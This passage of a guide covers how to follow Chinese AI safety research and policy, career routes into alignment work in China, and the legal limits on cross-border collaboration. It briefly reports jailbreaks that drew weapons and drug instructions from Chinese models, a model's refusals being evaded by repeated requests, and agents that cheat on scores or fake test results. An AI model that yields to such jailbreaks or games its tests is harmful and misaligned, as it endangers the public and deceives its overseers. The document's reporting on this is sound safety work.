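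A reader who doesn't know Chinese can find such passages with a browser's translation tool and a few search terms, such as 失控 ("out of control"), 欺骗 ("deception"), 对齐 ("alignment") and 拒绝关闭 ("refuse to shut down"). This takes a few minutes and will catch much of what a short summary leaves out. The translation may be clumsy, so it is best to ask a Chinese speaker before relying on its exact wording.

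### Common errors of interpretation

Foreign readers often treat a Chinese document as a statement by "China" without checking who wrote it. These recent examples run roughly from the most official to the least:

| Document | Who is behind it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026 | Three government bodies, including the internet regulator | Binding law: platforms with over 100,000 monthly users must submit a security assessment |
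| White paper on arms control, November 2025 | The State Council's information office | Official policy |
| Report on AI safety, November 2025 | CAICT | Advice from a think tank under a ministry |
| Model AI law | Scholars led by Zhou Hui | A proposal that nobody has to adopt |
| Article on superintelligence in Study Times, September 2026 | Zeng Yi | What a prominent scientist wants officials to hear |
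| Blog post on the AI race, September 2026 | Liu Shengyu | One DeepSeek employee's opinion |

*An expert draft is not a law.* Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, leads one of two groups of scholars that have written model AI laws. He has also argued in a journal that the State Council should be able to suspend the development of AI systems that threaten human survival. A headline about a Chinese law against superintelligence would misreport this proposal. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. A draft's Chinese title usually shows its status. 建议稿 means a suggested draft, while government bodies use 征求意见稿 for a draft that is open for public comment and not yet in force.

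CAICT is a think tank, so its ranking of loss of control doesn't show that the Chinese government gives that risk the same priority, and a ministry could publish something quite different the following month. CAICT still deserves attention because it helps write standards. According to ChinAI, the January report's four authors had affiliations including the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. CAICT's reports are good evidence of which ideas are circulating among officials.

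Where an expert publishes also matters. Study Times belongs to the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials. In an article there, Zeng argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until people can be sure of controlling it, and warned of an AI "Chernobyl moment". Colville takes the article as a sign that the Party may be listening more to such warnings. That is reasonable, but the article isn't evidence that the Party agrees with Zeng.

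*Anquan can mean both "safety" and "security".* Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, has the bilingual text of the commitments framework that CAICT and others presented in July 2025. The Chinese title uses the single word *anquan* where the English title has "security and safety".

Slogans cause similar trouble. When Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" (开源开放) at the World AI Conference in 2026, the Wall Street Journal and others took him to mean open-source AI models. Colville traces the phrase to the national AI plan of 2017, where it seems to cover any sharing of research or technology that could help Chinese AI. State media had used it in March for chip designs. Colville thinks Xi left room to keep the most capable models closed. Two days after Xi's endorsement, Alibaba announced that its next model would be open-source, after keeping the previous one closed. That gives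 the newspapers' reading some support, but one company's decision about one model doesn't show that Xi was promising to open all of them.

When a Chinese policy document omits a risk, that is weak evidence that the government is unconcerned about it. The arms control white paper mentions the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals but doesn't mention AI in its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Concordia AI suggests that the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had recently co-hosted. Other Chinese government bodies have discussed biological and nuclear risks from AI.

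### How to check Concordia AI

Concordia AI publishes the main newsletter, the annual report, the database of papers and a risk monitor. Its work also reaches readers through other publications. In late 2025 its staff provided insights for a Nature article about China's role in AI governance, a Nature editorial cited its work, and the People's Daily and South China Morning Post covered its risk monitor. A Concordia AI publication comes first in the China x AI Reference List's sections on domestic policy, standards, evaluations, ethics, safety funding and international governance. Wagner, who writes for Concordia AI's newsletter, helped compile the list. Several articles that give the same figure may therefore all have taken it from Concordia AI.

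Concordia AI's staff also do the kind of research counted in its database. For example, Brian Tse and his colleague Duan Yawen contributed to a Peking University-led paper on AI deception.

China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes Concordia AI as a well-connected group that amplifies China's regulations and promises. It mainly argues that outsiders should judge China by how its models behave. China Media Project's testers used a jailbreak about three years old to get instructions for making explosives, anthrax and drugs from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, and they easily got the same from DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI terminated the testers' accounts after a single such prompt.

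These were informal tests by journalists, so they provide little evidence of how Chinese models compare with all American ones. The DeepSeek result does have independent support from the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that testers could get around a newer DeepSeek model's refusals on cyber tasks by repeating the request a few times. Alibaba may have improved, since a similarly old jailbreak used by Neo Research failed on the later Qwen3.6-Max.

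The criticism of Concordia AI is only partly fair. Issue #24 reported weak safeguards in Chinese coding models and little interest in AI safety among political leaders at the World Internet Conference. An organisation that only wanted to make China look good would have left these out. The greater risk comes from its choice of topics, because a newsletter about safety reports on the people who work on safety, and a regular reader can easily overestimate how important they are in China.

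Readers can easily check a claim about a document by opening the link and finding the passage. For claims about institutions, the Carnegie Endowment is a useful alternative source, as in the study of CnAISDA by Singer and colleagues. Model scores are best compared with those from a government tester such as the UK's institute, provided both tested the same version of the model.

Paper counts take more work to check. A sceptic could draw 20 random papers from the database and see whether each meets Concordia AI's four conditions. If all 20 do, the share of wrongly included papers is probably below 14%, because a share of 14% or more would leave less than a 5% chance of that result. If a few don't, the sample gives a rough idea of how far to discount the total.

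That test can't reveal papers that Concordia AI missed. To find those, the sceptic could take the publication lists of two or three Chinese professors, mark the papers that meet the conditions and look for them in the database. Ideally, at least one professor would be from outside the key groups, whose work Concordia AI is more likely to overlook. Both checks might take only an afternoon, and they would help everyone who quotes the figures.

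### A weekly routine

A technical researcher can keep up in about an hour a week by alternating between the research sections of AI Safety in China and the China AI Bulletin, which each come out roughly every fortnight, and reading the experiments in one paper. PACEbench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that Shanghai AI Lab and others built in 2025, shows why the experiments are worth reading. The seven models tested could exploit some single flaws, but they did much worse on networks of several machines and never got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world hacking.

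"Current" meant 2025, and by July 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as closed models released only four months earlier, according to the British tests that Colville describes. Researchers should therefore note which models a paper tested before relying on its conclusion. They should also check the technical papers that Chinese companies publish with new models once a month, because much of the information about misbehaving agents appears there first.

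For a policy analyst, two or three hours is more realistic. The China AI Bulletin opens with a summary that takes about a minute to read, and Trivium's longer weekly episode gives more context. The analyst should then open the week's most important Chinese document, record its title, date, issuing body and legal status, and copy any sentence worth quoting word for word. After a few months, these notes will show whether a striking phrase is new or has been in official documents for years, as with "open source and openness". AI Under Heaven has no fixed schedule, so it's best to subscribe and read each issue when it arrives.

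A newcomer without Chinese could begin with 45 minutes a week: one brief from AI Safety in China and one or two readings from the China x AI Reference List. The list advises people without Chinese or experience of living in China to be cautious about forming very strong views from a few sources. The first weeks are best spent on how the party and the state work, since most of the errors above are about who has authority. After that, the newcomer could add one ChinAI translation a month, reading it before Ding's takeaways and then comparing the two to practice noticing what a summary leaves out.

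## Routes into alignment work for people in China

Most people who do alignment research in China are graduate students and professors, so the first step for most students there is to find a supervisor. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 looking for counterparts to America's safety non-profits. He reports in the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* that he mostly met professors with conventional academic careers. One, who had published extensively on AI safety, told him that colleagues didn't compare their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch, and wondered whether Americans really did.

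| Route | Usual way in | Pay | Who chooses the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's or doctorate | Entrance exam, or nomination by the student's own university | Basic doctoral grant of 15,000 yuan a year at centrally run universities, plus top-ups | The supervisor, and later the student |
| State-backed laboratory | Research internship or joint doctorate | Rarely published | The head of the programme |
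| Company | Internship or campus recruitment | Informal 2023 guesses: from $30,000 a year, or $100,000 for top graduates | Managers |
| Commercial testing firm | Direct application | Rarely published | Customers |
| Independent organisation | Advertised vacancy | $76,000–108,000 a year for one specialist post at Concordia AI | The organisation and its funders |
| Degree or fellowship abroad | International application | About HK$28,000 a month for a Hong Kong PhD Fellowship in 2025–26 | A supervisor or mentor |

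### The argument on LessWrong in 2023

*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023) is a bleak account of the field, posted in April 2023 on LessWrong, an English-language forum with a long history of discussing AI risk. Lao Mein, who lived in China, wrote that most people on Chinese AI safety forums were expatriates or lived outside the country. He knew of one significant organisation, Concordia AI, which was only trying to attract people to the field, and one technical alignment group, CSAGI, whose founder was paying for everything himself. He blamed a shortage of people who understood both Western funders and Chinese engineers. He also thought effective altruism, the movement behind much Western AI safety work, put Chinese people off because they distrusted appeals to altruism.

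The replies were mixed. One reader complained that the post contained almost no evidence. Another, a Chinese reader who hadn't lived in the country since 2015, knew many young people there who wanted to do good. This reader had recently given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety, which got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. A third thought efforts to build the field lacked money and, above all, people, so anyone who could help could make a big difference. Someone from CSAGI confirmed that a lack of funding was slowing its research.

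Lao Mein's colleagues told him that AI risk sounded interesting and that they might change jobs if a company paid well to work on it. In his follow-up, *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), he therefore proposed paying researchers generously to do respectable technical work such as interpretability. He guessed that 10–20 people in China had jobs in AI safety and that fewer than ten did technical alignment work. He wanted to join them, but a university had just turned him down for a graduate degree, and he planned to take online machine learning courses.

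Lao Mein's estimate of the number of technical researchers was probably too low even then. Five months later, Concordia AI found at least thirteen laboratories with recent safety papers, though it used a broader definition. Lao Mein had looked mainly at forums and organisations connected with effective altruism, and most Chinese professors don't take part in either. He also predicted that nothing would change in another five years if things continued as they were, but research output has since grown several times over.

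Lao Mein was closer to the truth about jobs. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in 2026 that worrying about AI could be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London, but in China was "more of a hobby". Although Chinese researchers now publish far more, he agrees with Lao Mein that the main practical problem is a shortage of safety jobs. A student can find a safety project fairly easily but can't count on a safety job afterwards.

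### A master's or doctorate

Students can enter a master's programme in two ways. A university can nominate its strongest final-year students to skip the national entrance exam and apply through a national system in September. Everyone else sits the exam in December, with papers in politics, a foreign language, mathematics and a specialised subject. Those with high enough marks go on to an interview in spring. Nominated students can also apply for a direct doctorate, which usually takes about five years. Universities normally assess doctoral applicants who already have a master's on their research record, references and an interview.

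Professors often talk to promising candidates well before the official dates, so it's worth contacting them in the spring of the third undergraduate year. Candidates can look for professors among the senior "anchor" authors in Concordia AI's database. The first author of a paper is often a student. If several students in a group have each written more than one safety paper, the professor probably has a lasting interest in the subject.

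An applicant can make a good impression by repeating part of the group's work. For example, Peking University released the data and code for Safe RLHF, and a student could test whether a small model trained on some of that data still behaves safely on new prompts. A page of results, including what went wrong, will be more persuasive than general writing about the future of humanity. It is also best to leave AI politics out of a first email. The professor Labenz questioned hadn't read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about a race to superintelligence, and called it "too political".

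Some supervisors work outside the best-known groups. When BAAI launched its FlagSafe testing platform in May 2026, its partners included Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Beihang University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). Students from other disciplines also have options. Liu Chao, a cognitive neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, is a deputy director of the Beijing laboratory for safe AI and superalignment, according to the university's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. For governance, the United Nations University hub at Tsinghua plans a dual master's degree and internships, according to CAST, China's national association for science and technology. Applicants should check whether the degree has started admitting students.

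Doctoral students usually receive far less than an engineer's salary, even though most get scholarships or pay from their supervisor on top of the basic grant, which dates from 2017. Students should ask what the full monthly amount is and how many years it lasts.

Students' freedom to choose a topic depends heavily on the supervisor. Some supervisors let students propose topics from the first year, while others assign work from their grants or company contracts. The field's interests also limit the choice. The Cognitive Revolution describes Chinese researchers as mostly working on systems that follow clear rules and accept correction. Labenz repeatedly asked whether anyone was trying to give an AI a character based on Confucian or other Chinese traditions, and found nobody. One professor explained that they were all engineers and hadn't studied philosophy. A student interested in such a project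 would have little competition but would struggle to find a supervisor who could judge the work.

After a doctorate, the main choices are an academic post, a state-backed laboratory or a company. Academic posts are scarce, and companies hire researchers mainly to improve their models. Probably the most common disappointment is that a student joins a research group to work on alignment, spends two years on the supervisor's other projects, and graduates with a CV that leads to an ordinary machine learning job. Prospective students can best protect themselves by asking the supervisor's former students where they work now and who chose their thesis topics.

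### State-backed laboratories

Shanghai AI Lab is the most promising of these for technical work because it has a dedicated safety programme. It takes enrolled students as research interns, and some universities offer joint doctorates with it. Joint doctoral students do much of their research at the lab but get their degree from the university, so they can use the lab's computing power and work with its researchers without first competing for a permanent post. Chaochao Lu led the lab's Safe AI work in April 2025, according to the participant list of SCAI (2025), the Singapore conference on AI, so his group's recent papers are a sensible starting point.

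CAICT and BAAI do many things besides safety, so an intern there may end up working on something else. Corvino also notes that standards bodies such as TC260 have few positions. Their committees are mostly made up of people employed elsewhere, so a graduate is more likely to contribute to a standard through an employer than to get a job at TC260.

Corvino expects a field organised around the state to be more hierarchical, and credentials to matter more in it. In practice, a graduate without a doctorate may write test code for years while others decide what to test. That can still be useful training, particularly for someone who later wants to evaluate models independently. Before joining, it would help to ask whether interns are credited as authors and whether the laboratory publishes unfavourable results.

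### Safety and evaluation teams at companies

Companies have far more jobs than the laboratories do, but few of them focus on severe risks from AI. Because *anquan* is such a broad term, better search terms for vacancies are 对齐 (alignment), 红队 (red team), 奖励模型 (reward model) and 智能体安全 (agent safety). Work on reward models is easy to overlook, but it deals directly with agents that cheat to get a high score.

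Large companies recruit most of their graduates in the autumn before graduation, and internships often lead to offers. Applicants need strong programming skills and usually some experience of training or testing language models. In 2023, Lao Mein guessed from memory that competent graduates whom a Western company might hire earned $30,000 or more, and that the best machine learning graduates earned over $100,000. These are the only broad pay estimates here, and pay has probably changed a lot since.

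80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance* also suggests advising an AI laboratory on safety policy. In China, much of that work would involve regulators, because some companies are in contact with the Cyberspace Administration of China weekly or even daily, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The role could suit someone who understands both models and regulations, but it could also become mostly paperwork.

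An applicant should ask whether the team can delay a launch if its testers find a serious risk, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks, or whether it can only report the problem. They could also ask the manager for an example of a result that the company published even though it looked bad. Such an example is better evidence of the company's priorities than a statement about its values.

Even someone who joins a company with good intentions may come to feel that nothing he does matters. According to ChinaTalk, Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who feels trapped in the AI race, expects to end up as a "mecha pilot" directing agents. He thinks that even sabotaging his company's training would change nothing. Safety work is less futile, since a better test can be useful whoever wins the race. But an employee surrounded by people who think like Liu may find it hard to keep arguing for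 a delay.

Chinese law allows an employer to bar departing staff who know its secrets from joining a competitor for up to two years, if it compensates them. A university or non-profit usually wouldn't count as a competitor, but another AI company probably would, so it's worth reading any non-compete clause before signing an employment contract.

### Testing firms and independent organisations

At a testing firm such as RealAI or BotSmart, a graduate can learn how systems from many companies fail, which is harder to do inside one developer. BotSmart automates some of its testing by using its own model to judge other models' output, according to ChinaTalk. The danger is that the graduate may spend most of their time helping customers pass the same content test. Someone considering an offer could ask what share of last year's contracts involved agents or dangerous capabilities.

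The work could become more interesting as agents spread. Corvino thinks the internet regulator is likely to punish companies after an agent does something wrong and leave them to solve the technical problem, so companies would want more thorough tests to avoid criminal liability. This is a prediction, though, and a poor reason to take an otherwise unattractive job.

Independent organisations have the fewest positions because they have little funding. Concordia AI is the obvious one to watch for openings. It has advertised posts in Beijing and Singapore, and in autumn 2025 it announced a hiring round, which The Cognitive Revolution listed with its interview of Brian Tse. These jobs suit people who write well in both English and Chinese and already know a technical or policy field. Many successful candidates will probably have worked or studied elsewhere first.

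Zhu Xiaohu started CSAGI alone and wanted to use mathematical logic to study an alignment problem, namely what happens to an AI's goals when its understanding of the world changes. Lao Mein found in 2023 that CSAGI's website had been dead for some time. Independent groups are well suited to unusual research like this, but a founder needs savings or a funder before giving up a salary.

### Degrees and fellowships abroad

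Hong Kong is often the easiest move for a mainland student who wants a doctorate in English. The Hong Kong PhD Fellowship Scheme accepts applicants from anywhere, normally closes at the start of December and pays several times the mainland's basic grant. The fellowship is extremely competitive, but departments also fund many students who don't win one. Mainland students need an entry permit, which their university sponsors, and graduates can usually stay for two years to look for work.

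Singapore has universities with strong AI departments and an AI Safety Hub, founded by Miro Plueckebaum. Getting a job there is harder than visiting. In 2025 an Employment Pass required a salary of at least S$5,600 a month (about US$4,300), and more for older applicants. AI Governance Exchange, the small group whose founders hoped to register in Singapore, had budgeted about US$4,000 a month for each of them, which is below that minimum.

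A student's choice of university in China can affect whether they can enter the US years later. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred graduate students and researchers from entering if American officials connect them with Chinese institutions that support China's military. Officials don't publish a full list of these institutions, but graduates of some universities have reported visa refusals, including graduates of Beihang, one of BAAI's FlagSafe partners. The UK requires Chinese citizens to get a security clearance called ATAS before they begin a doctorate in computer science. It is free but can take more than a month, so it is best to apply as soon as they have an offer.

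Short fellowships can also be hard to join from China. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, takes place mainly in Berkeley and London. Anthropic's fellowship has required applicants to already have permission to work in the US, UK or Canada, which excludes most people living in China. Applicants to any programme should ask whether it sponsors visas, whether they could take part remotely and what happens if a visa arrives late.

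People who stay abroad can still use their knowledge of China. In May 2026 ChinaTalk advertised jobs at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, for senior generalists and grantmakers with a China background. The jobs weren't entry-level and may have closed, but they suggest that a few years of experience in both countries is valuable.

### Courses and reading groups

A student can learn the basics without leaving China, though mostly in English. These are some of the main options:

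- *BlueDot Impact* runs online courses on AI safety, with readings and group discussions. They need no visa and little technical background.
- *ARENA* publishes free programming exercises on interpretability and reinforcement learning. Its taught course is in London, but students can do the exercises at home.
- *SPAR* matches people with mentors for part-time remote research, so it is one of the few ways to get a foreign reference while living in China.
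- *AI Alignment*, a long survey led by researchers at Peking University, has a Chinese version and is the best starting point for someone who reads technical material more easily in Chinese.

Access to software can be a bigger problem than admission. Some exercises use Google's online notebooks, which mainland networks block. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their models in mainland China. Students can run most small experiments on an open-weight Chinese model, but they should tell a mentor about these restrictions before agreeing on a project.

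Finding people to study with is harder. *dorms for ai safety*, by a writer who lives between London and Beijing, laments that China has nothing like the community in Berkeley, even though new organisations have arrived. The writer proposes a residential programme at a leading Chinese university, where students would take courses from BlueDot and ARENA, work together and get help finding a job. The writer isn't sure that this is feasible, and helping students find jobs would be the hardest part.

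Tsinghua's College of AI launched something similar, an AI safety hub, in July 2026. Labenz attended the opening, where speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as models. They counted about sixteen such hubs worldwide and wanted to send students abroad and host foreign residents. Tsinghua announced the launch only in Chinese. Students elsewhere can ask the college whether they can attend its events.

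### An invented example: three choices in Shanghai

Lin is an invented final-year computer science student at a university in Shanghai. It is October, and she has three possibilities:

- A direct doctorate, starting next September, with five years of funding at 70,000 yuan a year. She would do part of her research at Shanghai AI Lab.
- A job testing agents at a local AI company for 350,000 yuan a year, starting in July.
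- An application for a 12-week fellowship in London, from June to August.

Over five years, the doctorate would pay 1.4 million yuan less than the job, not counting pay rises. If her parents depend on her income, that may be reason enough to take the job.

Lin is unlikely to get the fellowship. If 5% of applicants get in and she has an 80% chance of getting a visa in time, her overall chance is 4%. Applying to five similar programmes would raise it to about 18% if the results were independent, but they aren't, because the same weakness in her CV or the same visa problem could keep her out of several. She should apply, since it takes only a few days, but she shouldn't turn down anything else while she waits.

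The fellowship also fits between graduation and the start of the doctorate, so she could do both. She probably couldn't combine the fellowship with the job unless the company let her start in September. If she gave up the doctorate and the job for London and found no work there, she would come home in autumn after missing the main recruitment season for her year.

Starting with the doctorate also makes it easier for Lin to change her mind. Her university can nominate her to skip the entrance exam only in her final undergraduate year. If she takes the job and later wants a doctorate on the mainland, she will probably have to sit the exam for a master's first. If she starts the doctorate and later wants a job in industry, her programming skills will still be useful, though she will have lost income.

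I think Lin should lean towards the doctorate if the supervisor is good. She contacts three of his former students. Two chose their own safety topics after the first year, but the third spent most of her time on a contract for a company and left with a master's. That is a reasonable record, but Lin should ask him how much contract work he expects and whether her place at Shanghai AI Lab is definite.

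If he avoids the question, the company is the better choice, as long as the team really tests agents. Lin could ask to speak to a prospective colleague and find out what that person did last week. If the answer is mostly checking blocked words, she would be giving up the doctorate for a well-paid content moderation job. If the colleague spent the week working out how an agent had faked its test results, Lin would learn a lot there and could spend her evenings on a remote project that she is free to publish.

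## How international researchers can work with Chinese groups

Foreign researchers can usually work with a Chinese safety group legally if everyone intends to publish the results and the project stays away from weapons, hacking and the inner workings of the largest models. It makes sense to choose a topic first, then find a partner, check the rules on both sides, pick a venue and start with something small. The topic comes first because it determines much of what the later steps involve. A joint test of whether AI agents report their mistakes may need only a few emails and a routine check, but lawyers would probably never approve a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen.

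### Choosing a topic

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of sharing safety research with a rival:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes models more useful as well as safer.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country that is ahead.
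- It could expose secrets about other technology. To estimate how much damage an AI could do to a country's networks, researchers may need to know where those networks are weak.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They judge that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification here means checking a claim someone has already made, such as that a model learned from a particular dataset. The two sides can agree in advance how much the check will reveal. For example, the Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, consist mostly of things both sides already know.

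In evaluation work, building a benchmark together carries little risk, but testing a model together may mean giving the partner privileged access to it. Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities are also sensitive, because they can make the model more capable in use. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks.

Bucknall and colleagues argued for these conclusions without measuring what past projects had leaked, and they left the benefits of each area for later work. One of the two lead authors works at the Safe AI Forum, which promotes this kind of cooperation. The paper predates the export rules of autumn 2026, which make joint work on some topics harder. The table applies the paper's reasoning, adjusted for those rules, to projects that a university team might propose.

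| Project | Difficulty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of honesty or bias in Chinese and English | Low | The team can publish everything, and it needs people who know both languages |
| Checking whether test questions leaked into training data | Low | It improves tests without improving models |
| Common definition and severity scale for AI incidents | Low | It needs no secret information, though politics may intrude |
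| Proving which data a model learned from | Moderate | The model's developer may have to open its records |
| Deepfake detection and hidden watermarks | Moderate | China may require licences for the best tools |
| Measuring computing power with special hardware | High | It may need details of chips, which both governments control |
| Red-teaming an unreleased model | High | The partner needs access to the model |
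| Tests of cyberattack, biological or chemical abilities | Very high | Good test questions can reveal dangerous knowledge |

Bucknall and colleagues place the identification of AI-made media under verification, one of the areas they consider easier for cooperation, but export controls could make joint work on deepfake detectors harder. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, lists detectors with at least 98% accuracy and recall among the technologies that would need a Chinese export licence. A joint detector that finds 97% of fakes would fall below that threshold, but a slightly better version could cross it. A team could avoid most of this problem by building a public test set for detectors instead.

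### Choosing a partner

For technical work, the best partner is usually a professor whose group has already published on the topic. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

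Chinese professors often have several affiliations, so a foreign researcher doing a background check should look up every institution on the professor's recent papers, along with the funders in the acknowledgements. The researcher can check these names against the US Entity List, their own country's sanctions lists, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of Chinese universities' military links. The tracker has no legal force, and its ratings can be much harsher than the US government's. For example, it rates Tsinghua as very high risk, though Tsinghua wasn't on the Entity List in 2025.

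Several institutions that do safety research are on the Entity List. Besides BAAI, they include Beihang University, Tianjin University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the company Z.ai, listed under its old name, Zhipu. Even a project with an unlisted university could involve a listed institution, for example if the team used FlagSafe, BAAI's testing platform.

Before a joint project starts, it helps to ask the professor who has to approve the paper and which subjects the group would rather avoid. A Chinese academic may be happy to study deceptive agents but unable to include questions about Xinjiang in a benchmark.

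### Rules outside China

US export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge, but not public information. They also generally exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish without restrictions. An American can therefore send a colleague in Beijing a published paper or a link to open code. The controls do apply to unpublished details of a controlled technology, even if the colleague is visiting California, because the "deemed export" rule treats sharing them with a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

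If the partner is on the Entity List, an American researcher needs a licence to send it anything the export rules cover. The rules don't cover public papers or open code, so a joint paper with a listed university can be legal. But many universities refuse such projects because the harm from one mistake could far outweigh the value of the paper. Europeans should also check the American rules, which can apply to American chips and software in other countries.

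Sharing computing power needs particular care. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. A European researcher who gives a Chinese co-author a login to their university's cluster could run into these limits. The simplest solution is for each side to run its experiments on its own computers.

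Researchers can also lose access to American models at short notice. In June the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models and later lifted the restriction, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. A project that depends on one closed model could stall for reasons unrelated to the partner.

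Universities usually also check whether someone could misuse the results, whether the partner has military links and what the political conditions are where the partner works. American researchers with federal grants must disclose foreign funding and appointments. In a May 2024 recommendation on research security, the EU's governments advised universities to assess such risks but didn't require them to. In Britain, a government team called RCAT advises universities on individual projects, and the Netherlands has a similar contact point.

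These offices tend to approve specific projects more readily. A proposal to write 400 office tasks and publish them all is easier to assess than one to "cooperate on AI safety", which could mean almost anything. A short written plan also helps if someone asks questions years later, which is quite possible in the US. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that two Republican lawmakers have opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI.

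### China's data rules

China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, govern what a Chinese partner can send abroad. Since March 2024, the rules have allowed data from academic cooperation to leave the country without a special procedure if it contains no personal information or "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. Small amounts of ordinary personal information are also exempt.

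Sharing invented tasks and AI models' answers to them should cause little trouble. Real users' conversations with a chatbot are much riskier to share, since people tell chatbots about their health and their employers. If the project needs such data, the Chinese group can analyse it in China and share only totals. A Chinese group with government funding may also have to deposit the data with its own university before giving it to a foreign journal.

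If an AI agent discovers an unknown flaw in a network product during a test, China's vulnerability rules bar the Chinese researchers from sharing unpublished details with their foreign co-authors. The partners should agree in advance that whoever finds such a flaw will report it to the product's maker and leave it out of the shared files.

### China's export controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The controls would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, emphasises that the bans and licence requirements were only a draft, but that a temporary duty to register exports of the same technologies took effect immediately.

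An exporter has to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or letting a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. The duty also covers exports already under way, so it could affect a joint project from last year if the Chinese side still has to deliver something. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests that the ministries want better data before they decide what to license.

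For large models, the draft covers "core technology" such as weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A model can qualify in any of three ways:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It meets a standard for world-leading performance.

Most university models are far too small. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens would need:

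$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

That is about 140 times below the threshold. Kimi K3 is above the size limit, but its weights are already public.

The draft's export controls could apply to small models too. It would ban exports of models trained on China's most sensitive "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", except for some models where important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total. It also lists high-performance agents and AI that finds software vulnerabilities. A Chinese group that wants to share an unpublished agent should read those entries closely, even if the agent runs on a small model.

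Research that is already public falls outside the draft. The status of open-source work is less clear. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports both that the controls wouldn't cover it and that it could get automatic licences, while the Beijing lawyers mention only the licences. The lawyers also describe a proposed automatic licence for international research projects. An automatic licence may still involve an application, so if open-source work needs one, a student might have to apply before uploading code.

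None of these exceptions was final when the comment period ended on 15 November, and Akin also considers the scope of the registration duty unsettled. The Chinese partner has to make this check because it is the exporter. The check should be simple for most benchmark projects, since test questions aren't on the list.

### Choosing a venue

For technical researchers, the best place to meet Chinese groups is usually an ordinary machine learning conference. The professors and students who write Chinese safety papers go to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where anyone can approach them at a poster. The specialised meetings below are harder to get into and mostly produce statements, though these can be good evidence of what both sides are willing to work on.

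The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS) are invitation-only meetings of senior scientists. The first was in Britain in 2023, followed by Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. In their Beijing statement, the scientists proposed red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice they called for research on verification, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues included that topic. A doctoral student is unlikely to be invited, but can cite these statements to show a cautious university that leading scientists in both countries want the work.

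The *Singapore Consensus* is a list of research priorities. The 2025 edition came out of a conference that April with participants from China, the US and elsewhere. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment, and identifies areas where even competitors have reasons to share results. The 2026 edition, which puts more emphasis on agents and misuse, is the better one for choosing a topic. Neither edition provides funding or a way to join a project.

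Concordia AI's forum at the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July, is easier to attend. It is a good place to meet people from Chinese companies, standards committees and laboratories within a day or two. Speakers at a state-organised conference have to be diplomatic, so the conversations afterwards may be more useful than the panels.

*Track 2 dialogues* suit policy experts. Their hosts choose the participants and usually keep the discussions private. The privacy makes it easier to speak frankly but leaves outsiders with little evidence of what the meetings achieve. They are a poor use of time for a researcher who needs publications.

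In October 2026 a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell, relying on Politico, reports that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Kwan Yee Ng said the Americans were especially interested in whether China would slow down if the US did and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks.

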